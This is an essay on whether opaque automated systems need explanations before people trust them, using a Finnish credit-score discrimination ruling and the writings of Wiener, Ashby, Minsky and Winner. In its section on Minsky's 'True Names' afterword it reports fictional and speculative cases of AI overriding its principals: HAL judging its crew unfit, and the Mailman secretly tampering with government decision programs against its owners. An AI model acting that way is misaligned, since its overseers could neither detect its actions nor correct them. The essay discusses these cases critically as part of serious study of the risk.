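# Whether Opaque Automated Systems Should Be Questioned or Trusted Without Explanation

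## What opacity, explanation and trust mean

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use automated systems to sort people and recommend what to do about them, and those people usually cannot see how a system reached its result. A system is opaque to a person who cannot account for its outputs, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or the system's complexity. Since about 1960, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have disagreed over whether such a system needs to come with an explanation before anyone trusts it, or whether a good record is enough. People often confuse several questions in this debate, and a small Finnish credit case helps to distinguish them.

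### A loan refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked why, the company first answered that it did not have to justify its decision. It then said it had used a rating from an outside scoring service, which used statistical methods to combine data from various databases. The company conceded that such a rating could differ considerably from the applicant's actual circumstances, and that this might seem unfair to him.

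The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office investigated for more than a year. He had no payment defaults on record, either with the company or in the national credit file, so the scoring system used his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue instead. It awarded points based on the share of each group that had a poor credit history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody had looked at his income, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000.

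His complaint contains four questions:

- Does the system work? The lender wanted to know who would fail to pay, and men do default more often than women. A score built on facts of that kind may beat guesswork over thousands of applicants and still tell the lender very little about one of them. For place of residence the tribunal rejected even the statistical claim: it held that nobody can deduce a person's ability to pay from where that person lives.
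- Why did it give this output? "Statistical methods" is true, and useless to the man who asked. The four factors and the points attached to them are an answer.
- Who may ask? The applicant asked and got nowhere. A public official with powers of investigation asked and got the list of factors.
- Should anyone use it at all? The tribunal decided that this lender should not. The company's country manager objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria.

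Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The tribunal ruled against the lender for discrimination, so it could have ruled the same way even if the score had predicted defaults very well. Explaining the score in full did not help the lender either, because the explanation exposed the practice. Nor did the ruling resolve the problem across the industry. The Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said in a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, that other creditors used similar scoring. Eight years later, Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, reported in its *Supervision release 8 April 2026* that some lenders still had not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

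### Where the term "black box" comes from

People now routinely call a system like that scoring service a black box, meaning that they know its inputs and outputs but its inner workings are hidden or not understood. The phrase began as neutral engineering shorthand. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, traces it to radar work in the Second World War, where it meant a circuit that performed in a certain way without the user needing to understand its layout. Radio engineers already treated components this way. On paper, they replaced a loudspeaker with a simpler circuit that had the same relation of input to output, so they did not have to calculate how the loudspeaker's cardboard vibrates.

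The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the same approach to a human being. Anti-aircraft shells took up to 20 seconds to reach a plane, so gunners had to aim at where the pilot would be, without being able to ask the pilot. As Najafi and Galison describe it, Wiener's device tracked the plane and projected its path from a statistical summary of its last several tens of seconds of movement. The device treated side-to-side rocking the same way whether it was caused by a nervous pilot, a design flaw or the wind. Officials who saw it found the predictions uncanny. But Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot did not transfer well to another.

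In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, turned the engineers' shorthand into a general theory as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby began with an engineer who has a sealed box with terminals for input and output and must deduce what he can about its contents. In one real case, a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. The engineer repeatedly sets the input and notes the output, building up a long record that Ashby called a protocol. Everything an observer can learn from the box is a rearrangement of that record.

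In Ashby's worked example, the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter takes seventeen readings and notes which output follows each combination of input and output. Whenever the input is α and the output is h, for instance, the next output is j. Each combination that occurs more than once is followed by the same output every time, so the experimenter can predict what the box will do without having seen inside it.

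The prediction is incomplete, however, because the record covers only seven of the eight combinations of input and output. The missing one is output g with input β. The box showed g once, at the very start, and no step in the record leads back to it, so the experimenter may never get to try that combination. Even a complete record would not identify the mechanism, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on. An engineer can wire that in indefinitely many ways, and the behaviour alone does not reveal which wiring is there. Tests from outside therefore give evidence about whether a system works for the inputs that somebody has tried, but much less about why it works.

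This didn't trouble Ashby much, because he thought it was the ordinary human situation. A child learning to use a door handle, for example, cannot see the mechanism that moves the latch. In The Hedgehog Review, the artist and researcher Kevin Hamilton describes how the black box became a metaphor for both the computer and the human mind after the war. People keep calling to "open the black box", treating the closed casing as a wrong to be put right, which is very different from how the radar laboratory saw it.

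### Three sources of opacity

What it would take to make an opaque system transparent depends on why it is opaque. The usual starting point is the researcher Jenna Burrell's 2016 typology of three types of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, defines each type.

One source of opacity is secrecy, where developers keep the training data, the algorithm or other components inside the organisation. As far as the account of the case shows, the Finnish score was opaque only in this way. Once the Ombudsman's office had the facts, a few sentences were enough to describe how the score worked. An authority can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the same lender to tell a complainant the logic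 of its automated decision and the consequences for the applicant.

Lack of technical training is another source of opacity. If Svea Ekonomi had sent the applicant the source code of the scoring program, a programmer could have followed it, but most buyers of building materials could not have. Disclosing the code does little for them unless someone explains it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that disclosing source code is appropriate in a high-stakes lawsuit over an accident but may add little to anyone's understanding in other situations.

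The third source of opacity is the scale of machine learning. Suppose the lender replaces its table of points with a neural network, a model that learns its internal numbers from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Even if the lender published every one of those numbers and hired an expert to read them, the expert would be unable to say why this applicant failed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people with the technical skill to understand such a machine may still fail to, because it has so many connections. So "technical illiteracy" is too narrow a name for the human side of the problem.

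It is less clear what kind of limit this is. In *Data over dialogue*, the third type is a "cognitive mismatch", in which the system's reasoning cannot be put in terms a human could grasp. *Practical Judgment* also allows for opacity in principle, but distinguishes it from cases in which the system is understandable and people run out of capacity. The difference matters for research because better tools could reduce a shortage of time and attention, but if the mismatch is real, every explanation in human terms will leave something out, however good the tools become.

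Other writers have revised the typology. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) attributes "shallow" opacity to power structures and "standard" opacity to the method of processing, while "deep" opacity concerns the information in the data itself and what new methods or additional data may reveal from it. Even full openness about the current model would not resolve deep opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Burrell's approach to AI governance and adds further sources of opacity, including strategic behaviour by the system that an authority is trying to govern. It keeps what is probably the most useful part of the original, the claim that different forms of opacity need different remedies, so that a disclosure law aimed at secrecy will not help people whose problem is the scale of the system.

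Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. A credit model can be opaque to the applicant because the lender keeps it secret, to the lender's sales staff because they have no training in statistics, and to its builders because it is too large for them to understand.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is an account of why a system produced an output, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Many philosophers have instead treated explanation as a relation between facts that holds whether or not anyone knows of it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that this view is of almost no use for automated decisions. They ask why a certain car is red. One could answer that it reflects light at wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that somebody painted it red, or that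 the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three can be good reasons at once, but which of them explains anything depends on whether the person asking is in a physics class or a car showroom.

They set three conditions for a reason to count as a practical explanation. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" fails, and they compare it to a parent's "because I said so". Svea Ekonomi's second answer also fails, on the second condition, because the man could do nothing with it. "You would have had the credit if you were a woman" meets all three conditions and also gives him grounds for a complaint.

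Their third condition is the one to be wary of. Some simplification is unavoidable when the listener is not an engineer, but an explanation can satisfy listeners, and even help them act, while misdescribing what caused the output. A person who sees only the explanation cannot check its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what actually caused the output.

An explanation can also cover either one output or a whole system, which Beaudouin and colleagues call local and global explanation. A local explanation identifies which of the Finnish applicant's characteristics lost him the points. A global one describes how the system awards points to everybody, which a regulator needs to know to see a pattern of discrimination. A person may have either without the other. For example, someone can know in general how a search engine ranks pages but not why one page came fourth. The right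 amount of detail varies too. In their example of a partly self-driving car, the driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised a cyclist and that he must take over at once. Engineers investigating a crash need a record of every stage of the car's decision, which would overwhelm the driver.

### Trust, reliance and the point of asking

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. Trust is willingness to depend on a system despite the risk of being harmed if it fails. One often occurs without the other. A clerk whose employer requires the use of a credit score relies on it, but may think it worthless. In lending, a mistaken refusal hurts the applicant, who goes without the loan, more than the lender, who relies on the score and loses one customer's business. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand,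 so more trust is not always better.

Beaudouin and colleagues cite Gerald Peterson's 1993 statement that neural networks would not enter critical applications unless people were convinced of their reliability, and that such trust required an understanding of the "inner workings". Only the second claim makes explanation necessary, since a long run of tests might convince people without it, subject to the gaps that Ashby's method leaves. Beaudouin and colleagues themselves want explanations, but hold that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its costs.

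Two attitudes can make it seem pointless to ask for reasons. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. The hard form treats this course as inevitable, while a softer form allows that social circumstances affect how people adopt a technology and what it then does. Asking for reasons cannot change the outcome if lenders will adopt automated scoring whatever anyone finds out about it. Automation optimism is the expectation that handing more tasks to machines will on balance benefit people. If scoring reliably leaves people better off, asking for reasons only delays the benefit. Svea Ekonomi's defence leaned towards the optimistic argument. According to Equinet, the company justified its procedures on economic grounds, and Pimiä agreed that statistics and AI often provide a quick and inexpensive solution.

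The case gives some reason to doubt both the determinist's conclusion and the optimist's. Automated credit scoring continued in Finland after the ruling, much as a determinist would expect, but the ruling changed what this lender could put into a score, and it came about because one man kept asking. Even if the optimist is right that such systems are beneficial on balance, a particular person can still lose out, and that person needs the reasons to find out whether the loss was a mistake.

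Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who died in 2016, wrote between 1960 and 1986 about programs that nobody, including their programmers, fully understands. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology born in 1944, wrote in 1977 about what it means for people to depend on systems that nobody can explain. Minsky's texts only partly support the common view of him as the optimist in this dispute, and the usual description of Winner as the critic is also a simplification.

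## Minsky on programs nobody fully understands, 1960 to 1986

Seven years before Minsky published his main essay on the subject, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind the wartime aiming device, warned that machines were beginning to act faster than people could understand them. He gave the lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People found that belief comforting because it seemed to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

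Wiener's main evidence was checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, scores the possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its earlier games, looks for the weights that best fit the games it won as opposed to those it lost or drew, and plays on with those weights. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it. It was still clumsy in the endgame, because it used one strategy throughout and a nearly empty board calls for another.

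Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would understand it too late. The problem he described was therefore a shortage of time, not a permanent mismatch between human and machine reasoning. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time, but he did not know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up.

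He concluded from this that people's understanding of a machine must keep pace with its performance. He also concluded that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, people must be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He illustrated the second point with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

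Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1981) still disagreed, calling Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers.

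Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but that does not answer Wiener. A programmer can write every rule by which a program learns and still be unable to predict what weights it will have after 20 hours of play. Minsky's 1967 essay is largely about the difference between writing rules and knowing what they will do.

### "It only does what its programmer told it to do"

Minsky attacked a respectable view. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) wrote in the business magazine *Fortune* that people must tell a computer how to do a task as well as what to do, in minute and comprehensive detail. Minsky called this kind of statement perfectly true in one sense and absolutely false in another in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (Minsky, 1967), a chapter in a book on computers and design.

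Programmers have to get the grammar exactly right, because a program in a language like FORTRAN will not run at all if it contains a spelling mistake. But they may still have only a vague idea of what the program will do, just as having to write fourteen lines does not make a poet precise. Minsky thought that people had confused the form with the content. He also disliked the phrase "nothing but", as in the claim that a program is nothing but a set of rigid rules. One could equally say that a house is nothing but an arrangement of building materials.

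Minsky described two ways for a programmer with a vague idea to proceed. He can decide on a range of acceptable results and be content if the program's behaviour falls within it. Or, if he doesn't know which procedure would be best, he can write a program that generates procedures or chooses between them. Minsky compared the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible in the hands of a beginner, and said that keeping a program's behaviour exactly within the intended range may be very hard.

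### The square-root program

Minsky started with the ordinary picture of a program as a sequence of instructions. His example, which he attributed to Isaac Newton, finds the square root of a number X. The program starts with a guess, R = 1. It divides X by R, then replaces R with the average of R and the result. It subtracts R squared from X to get an error, V. If V is greater than 0.001 or less than -0.001, the program repeats the process from the division. Otherwise it stops and, in the archived listing, prints V, though Minsky evidently meant R.

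For X = 2, the program goes round three times:

| Pass | R | R × R | Error V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 2.0069 | −0.0069 |
| 3 | 1.4142 | 2.000006 | −0.000006 |

A reader can understand every line of this program without seeing why its guesses close in on the right number. Minsky noted that it takes a mathematical analysis to show that they do. Until somebody has done that, he wrote, one should think of the program as expressing a useful but poorly understood idea.

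The analysis is short in this case. If R is too big, then X divided by R is too small, so the true root lies between them and their average is a better guess. Whether R is above or below √X, the next guess is too high by (R − √X)² / (2R). Because the formula squares the error, a small error becomes a much smaller one. With X = 2, the guess 1.5 is too high by about 0.086, the next by about 0.0025, and the one after that by about 0.000002.

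A person who knows none of this can still check the answer by squaring 1.4142 and getting a result very close to 2. The same is true of another of Minsky's examples, Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT, which solved some algebra problems stated in English. In one problem, Mary is 24, twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now, and the task is to find Ann's age. Anyone can check an answer of 18 by going back six years, to when Mary was 18 and Ann was 12, and confirming that 24 is twice 12. The check doesn't depend on how the program got 18. Machine-checked proofs rely on the same separation between finding an answer and verifying it.

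The check needs care when X is small, though. If X is 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, but Minsky's program stops at about 0.032, more than three times too large. The square of 0.032 is about 0.001, which is just close enough to 0.0001 to pass the program's test. A person who squares the answer and compares the result with X will see that the square is about ten times too big. So even in an eight-line program, the stopping rule can produce results that a programmer thinking about numbers like 2 would not expect.

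Many automated decisions have no check of this kind. When Svea Ekonomi refused credit to the Finnish applicant, nobody could find out whether he would have repaid the loan, because he never got it. The lender could compare its scores with the later behaviour of people it had accepted, but not of people it had turned away. In such cases, the argument for judging the answer and ignoring the method is much weaker than it is for square roots.

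### A program as a court of law

Minsky next compared a program to a set of courts that hear cases. He took the comparison from a 1964 MIT doctoral thesis by Bertram Raphael, who had written a program that collected facts from typed English sentences and answered questions about them. The word "has" was a difficulty because it can mean "owns" or "has as a part". To interpret a sentence of the form "x has y", the program called a subprogram that reviewed everything already recorded about y.

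If the record showed y only as a part of things, the subprogram took "has" to mean "has as a part". If it showed y only as something that others own, the subprogram took "has" to mean "owns". If it showed neither, the program prompted the user to rephrase. If it showed both, the subprogram checked whether x belonged with the things that have y as a part or with the owners of y, and prompted the user to rephrase if this did not determine the meaning.

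These rules are simple, but their effects depend on what the program has already been told. In Minsky's example, a user types that a chain is part of a bicycle, and then that a power-saw has a chain. The program correctly takes the chain to be part of the saw. The user adds that John owns a chain, and then types that a cuckoo-clock has a chain. This time the program outputs a request to rephrase, because chains are now recorded both as parts and as property, and a cuckoo-clock is neither a bicycle nor a person. The additional true fact has made the program less able to handle a sentence like one it has just interpreted correctly. Raphael pointed out that the order of the sentences could also produce mistakes. If "Dick has a chain" had come before "John owns a chain", the program's rules would have wrongly made the chain a part of Dick.

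A large program may contain many of these courts, each able to call on others. Minsky argued that thinking of such a program as a sequence is then meaningless. The programmer has written the legal principles but has only a sketchy idea of when each court will sit and which others it will consult. Minsky wrote that people need computers because they cannot foresee all the interactions, and he did not regard the programmer's sketchy understanding as bad workmanship.

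### Advice, patches and hope

In the last of Minsky's three pictures, a program is a collection of advice. His example was PILOT, a system that Warren Teitelman described in his 1966 MIT thesis. It let a programmer change a program from outside by typing in statements, without rewriting it. Teitelman used it on a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank.

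Teitelman's first version of the program searched for moves that made progress across the river, and the missionaries were eaten. He then typed in advice to reject any move that left unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on a bank if there were missionaries on both banks. This works because there are three of each, so if missionaries outnumber cannibals on one bank, cannibals outnumber missionaries on the other. The rule applies only when both banks have missionaries because cannibals alone on a bank can't harm anyone.

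Minsky was interested in how little Teitelman needed to know to add the advice. Teitelman did not have to know how or where the program measured progress. But for the same reason, he could not be sure that the advice would always take effect. Somebody might have changed another part of the program so that in certain situations it never measured progress, and then a missionary would get eaten anyway.

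The person who finds the eaten missionary can either study the whole program until he understands it and can properly repair the fault, or guess what went wrong and type in another piece of advice. As the patches accumulate, Minsky wrote, the programmer loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead of know", watching the program as if it were an unpredictable individual. He said this was already true of some big programs and would soon get worse, because time-sharing would let several programmers work on one program from different consoles, each testing it on different examples and adding advice independently. The program would become more effective, but none of them would understand all of it.

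He added in brackets that this would not always succeed. Interactions between patches might make the program worse, and "no one might be able to fix it again!" He concluded that people who say a program does only what its programmer told it to do have overlooked the basic point that "there isn't any one programmer."

Minsky described the loss of understanding as a drawback that came with more powerful programs, and he admitted that such a program could become impossible to repair. He used this mainly to argue against sceptics about what computers can do. He did not discuss whether a bank or an army should depend on such a program, and his own examples harmed nobody when they failed. Langdon Winner examined the same loss of understanding a decade later from the point of view of the people who depend on the system. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, used it to argue against relying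 on such programs.

The essay's reasoning about opacity also has a gap. Minsky showed that programmers can lose track of their programs, but not that they must do so to get powerful ones. Teitelman's programmer could study the program before he patches it. He may skip this because it takes longer, and each patch he adds without studying the program makes it slower to study the next time. On this account, some of the opacity results from choices about how to spend a programmer's time, which an employer or a regulator could influence. The court example is harder to deal with in that way, because each rule is easy to understand but the rules might interact in too many situations for the programmer to anticipate.

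### The afterword to *True Names*

Minsky returned to the subject in 1984, in an afterword to *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), a story by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its characters enter computer networks through electrodes on their scalps and experience them as a world of magic, with swamps, castles and spells. Minsky thought the story was really about how people cope with things they do not understand. He began with a driver who does not know how the engine works, and a passenger who does not know how the driver works.

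Minsky answered that people cope by analogy. When the inside of a thing is too strange or complicated, they attach a familiar symbol to the part of its behaviour they can follow. Suppose an architect invents a new way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. If the architect adds a rectangular outline, a knob at waist height and a sign reading "EXIT", every visitor will know what it is for. The decoration misrepresents how the device works, but it correctly shows people how to use it. He wrote of this decorated device, "Who cares how it works, so long as it works!"

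The icons on a computer screen serve the same purpose. Apple had just brought them to a wide public with the Macintosh, and Minsky observed that icons showing how programs work had been less successful than icons showing what they do. He expected programming, too, to focus on what a program should do. People would express this in words, gestures or examples, and large "intention-understanding" programs would write the code. Nobody would have to bother with the details, because "no user really cares about how a program works", only about its effects.

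This reasonably describes a person walking through a door, who can see at once whether it led to the right room. It leaves out people who are affected by a program but don't use it. Svea Ekonomi used the Finnish credit score and may well have cared only about the results, while the applicant cared a great deal about how the score worked.

The sentence also depends on users being able to tell whether a program is doing what they want. Vinge's plot contains a good counterexample, which Minsky does not discuss. The United States government has relied on automated central planning for thirty years, and an unknown intruder, the Mailman, has been altering the programs that make the decisions. Nobody noticed from the decisions alone, and officials found out because a few departments still kept their main records on paper, which did not match. About thirty per cent of the decision programs that they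 could check directly showed tampering, and they could not tell who was benefiting.

### Three risks

Immediately after saying that no user cares how a program works, Minsky warned of "very serious risks" in the future he had just described. The first risk in the published afterword is self-deception. Minsky thought people were wrong to believe that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it, because a person does not contain a simple inner self with a single set of clear wishes. Wiener's second requirement was that people be sure the purpose in the machine was the one they really desired. If Minsky is right, this is harder to do, because people may have several conflicting desires and no settled purpose to compare with the machine's.

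Another danger comes from letting a servant choose how to reach a goal, whether or not the servant is a program. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more ways things can go wrong, and the master may find out too late that the servant misinterpreted the goal. Minsky cited the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used in 1960. Minsky described the mistake as trying "to escape the responsibility of understanding how our wishes will be realized", which is hard to reconcile with citing his text as a reason not to care how things work.

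It also changes how his 1967 essay reads. There he told programmers that a wide range of acceptable results was an advantage, since it gave them more freedom in how to write the program. By 1984 he was saying that freedom in the choice of methods exposes people to accidents. The two claims are compatible, because this freedom can expand what programmers are able to express and still endanger people who rely on the result. But someone who read only the earlier essay would think vagueness much less risky.

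Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come with programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to build them for the power and to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might first ask to be told what to wish for. He thought a slight accident of careless design could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. His illustrations all came from fiction, including the spaceship computer HAL, which judges its human crew unfit for their mission, and Vinge's Mailman, which he described as having "motives of its very own".

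Near the end of the story, though, one of Vinge's characters explains that the Mailman was a defence program left over from a research project and was protecting the network from everybody, including its owners, as its designers had built it to do. The Mailman therefore fits the misinterpreted servant at least as well as the machine with new motives. The difference affects what kind of explanation would have helped. Someone who reads a badly worded instruction carefully might spot the problem in advance, but goals that a program acquires by changing itself would not be in the original instructions.

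The afterword exists in more than one version. A draft in MIT's files, Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, is dated 1 October 1984 and repeats several paragraphs in slightly different wording. It emphasizes the sentence about users not caring, which the printed book does not. It also puts the danger of leaving the means to a servant first and self-deception second, so the warning against giving up understanding follows even more closely on the claim that nobody cares about it. The draft ends after the risks, while the book continues at length about the human mind. A later text, Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, has the old date but describes itself as considerably revised. It keeps the draft's order and adds a practical reason for understanding a mechanism, which is that someone who knows how it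 works is better at repairing it and adapting it to new purposes.

Every version includes both Minsky's remark about users and the warning that follows it, so none supports the reading that he simply told people to trust what works.

### How little people know of their own thinking

Most of the second half of the published afterword is about how little people know about themselves, which Minsky had already discussed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982). That essay repeats the 1967 argument with some different examples. One is the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. The programmer writes rules of the form "if there is a difference of this kind, try this method" without needing to know when each rule will apply or which method will solve the problem. Minsky then argued that critics who deny that machines can be aware of themselves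 give people too much credit. He claimed that instead of observing their own thinking, people make up theories about it and mistake the theories for observation.

He repeated the point in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), which presents a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent. In its section on *Consciousness*, he explains how a walking person turns a corner. Walkers first tip themselves towards the inside of the turn, then catch themselves on the next step. If they only took a longer step on one side, as a rower pulls harder on one oar, they would fall towards the outside. Hardly anyone knows they turn this way, though they do it every day. They are aware only of the intention to turn, which starts the process much as pressing a pedal speeds up a car's engine.

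Minsky thought the same was true of thinking. When people are asked how they found the solution to a problem, they say that it "occurred" to them. In the 1982 essay, he suggested that people use logic less to solve problems than to explain the solutions afterwards, to others and to themselves. He also guessed that thousands of mental "censors" block bad ideas before a person becomes aware of them, so an account of someone's line of thought leaves out most of what shaped it. If so, people construct many of their reasons afterwards, and it is doubtful that those reasons describe how they actually thought. Minsky supported this with everyday examples and his own theory, not with experiments. The walking example is stronger than the one about censors because readers can test it by turning a corner.

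Minsky saw no reason in principle why people could not build machines that explained themselves better than people do, by giving them ways to watch their own mechanisms. In a shorter revision of the essay, he proposed that a program too slow to follow itself while running could keep records and examine them later. The hard part would be giving it enough common sense to use what it found. He thought a robot might need some insight into its own abilities before anyone could safely give it a long task. But he expected such self-descriptions to be simplified, because no interesting machine can compute fast enough to work out in advance exactly what it will do.

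### From opaque people to opaque machines

These observations suggest an argument for trusting opaque machines, although Minsky did not state it in this form. People depend on one another all the time, often sensibly, even though they cannot see how other people's minds work, or even their own. So being unable to see how a machine works is no reason to refuse to depend on it.

The argument does show that understanding the mechanism is not always necessary for reasonable trust, since a passenger can reasonably get into a car without a theory of the driver's brain. It also counts against replacing a credit score with a loan officer in the belief that the officer is transparent. In the Finnish case, the Ombudsman's office obtained a list of the points behind the score, but no ombudsman could get such a list of what went into a loan officer's judgment. The officer may mark down applicants from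 remote villages without being aware of it.

But the passenger has reasons to trust the driver, who has held a licence for years without a serious accident, wants to get home alive too, and will be in trouble with the law if he drives recklessly. The argument from human opacity applies to a machine only if something takes the place of these assurances, and Minsky's and Wiener's own texts give reasons to doubt that something always will.

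A machine can have a track record, often a longer one than any person's. Wiener noted that Admiral Nelson judged enemy fleets by how they had fought before, and that chess players judge each other the same way. But he added that a player must also decide how much weight to give old games, which become less useful as the style of play changes. Software can change much more suddenly than a person. If several programmers have patched a program since last month, last month's results are partly the record of a different program. The record can also mislead when conditions are new, as with Wiener's checkers program, which played well until the board was nearly empty.

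Shared motives are harder to replace. Minsky explained that people doing different jobs can understand one another because they grow up in similar ways and so share a large stock of common sense, though he thought they overestimate how well they communicate. A passenger does not have to tell a driver to stay out of the river, because the driver already knows to and also wants to. The programs Minsky described had no such background, so he worried that they might carry out a wish in a way nobody intended. People can also hide bad motives, but others have had a lifetime of practice at spotting this in people and much less practice with machines.

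In Minsky's view, legal liability depends on a useful fiction. In his 1982 essay, he called the idea of a single self inside each person bad science, but said that without it there could be no responsibility and no sense of right or wrong. He recommended leaving it alone in social life because replacing it would be too risky. The law can punish a driver because it treats him as one person who chose what he did, whatever the processes in his brain were doing. It cannot usefully punish a program, so it has to find a person or an organisation behind it. That can be difficult because, as Minsky remarked, there isn't any one programmer. If a fault comes from the way several people's patches interact, perhaps none of them was careless. A court can still hold the organisation that uses the program responsible, as the Finnish tribunal did with a lender that had obtained its score from another company.

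## Winner on depending on systems nobody can explain, 1977

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner asked what could make it reasonable to fear that technology has slipped out of human control, a fear common in modern fiction, philosophy and politics. Part of his answer, in the seventh chapter, was that society as a whole had suffered a loss of understanding like the one Minsky had described among programmers.

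### Makers who don't know their own work

Winner started from a belief, dating back to the Greeks, that people know best what they have made. Aristotle ranked craft above experience because an experienced worker knows that something works, while a master of the craft knows why and can explain it. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that geometry is certain because people draw its lines and figures themselves, and he hoped for the same certainty about the state, which people also make. The saying that a computer does only what its programmer told it belongs to the same tradition.

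This may still be true of a potter, but modern production divides a task into pieces and puts the pieces back together. The public gets the finished thing, while the knowledge behind each piece stays with the specialists who work on it. Nobody has time to learn more than a few specialties, so everyone, specialists included, depends on things they could not design, build or repair. The writer Arthur Koestler had described modern man as an "urban barbarian" who uses taps, switches and central heating without any interest in the principles behind them, and he blamed a refusal to learn. Winner accepted the description but replied that nobody could learn enough even by trying.

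He supported this with a measure he called relative ignorance, the amount of available knowledge that a person does not comprehend. By some estimates at the time, scientific knowledge was doubling every ten years. If one person can master only a fixed amount, that person's share of the total falls to an eighth in thirty years. The arithmetic is right, but it shows less than Winner needed. By this measure, people become more ignorant whenever somebody else discovers something, even if they know more than they did last year and have all the knowledge they need for their own decisions. The Finnish loan applicant needed to find out how the lender had scored him, whatever his share of human knowledge.

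Winner also used ignorance to explain why people talk about technology as if it were alive. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had written that "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind, had become a reality with its own laws and tolerated no judgment from outside. Winner compared this to the word "soul". A sceptic may say that people use that word for what they cannot yet explain about human beings, and need it less as biology and psychology advance. People may use the idea of autonomous technology in a similar way, for complex everyday events they cannot make sense of. If so, they feel that machines have a will of their own largely because the machines are opaque to them.

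### Manifest and concealed complexity

Winner used "manifest social complexity" to describe a society with so many specialised parts, and so many connections between them, that nobody can grasp the whole. The parts are visible, but a person could spend a week watching the staff of a bank, a railway and a power station and still be unable to say how they all fit together.

"Concealed electronic complexity" arises when those connections move inside a machine. Winner's examples were banking, travel reservations, factory management and the distribution of products, which people had once handled face to face or on paper. By 1977 computers did this work with electrical impulses, out of public view. He thought instant computerised accounting might replace money in another decade or so. People still use notes and coins nearly fifty years later.

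Winner noted only in passing that a person had to attend to each step in the older arrangement, but this matters more than he suggested. Nobody in a paper-based bank understood the whole bank either, but a customer with a complaint could in principle go from desk to desk and ask each clerk what he had done, which is no longer possible once a computer takes over the steps.

On the other hand, a computer's steps are often easier to recover than a clerk's reasons, as the list behind the Finnish score showed. Electronics can hide a transaction from the public while giving the machine's owner a more exact record of it. For programs simple enough to read, then, concealed complexity mostly changes who can know what happened, and an authority that can demand the record can reverse that change.

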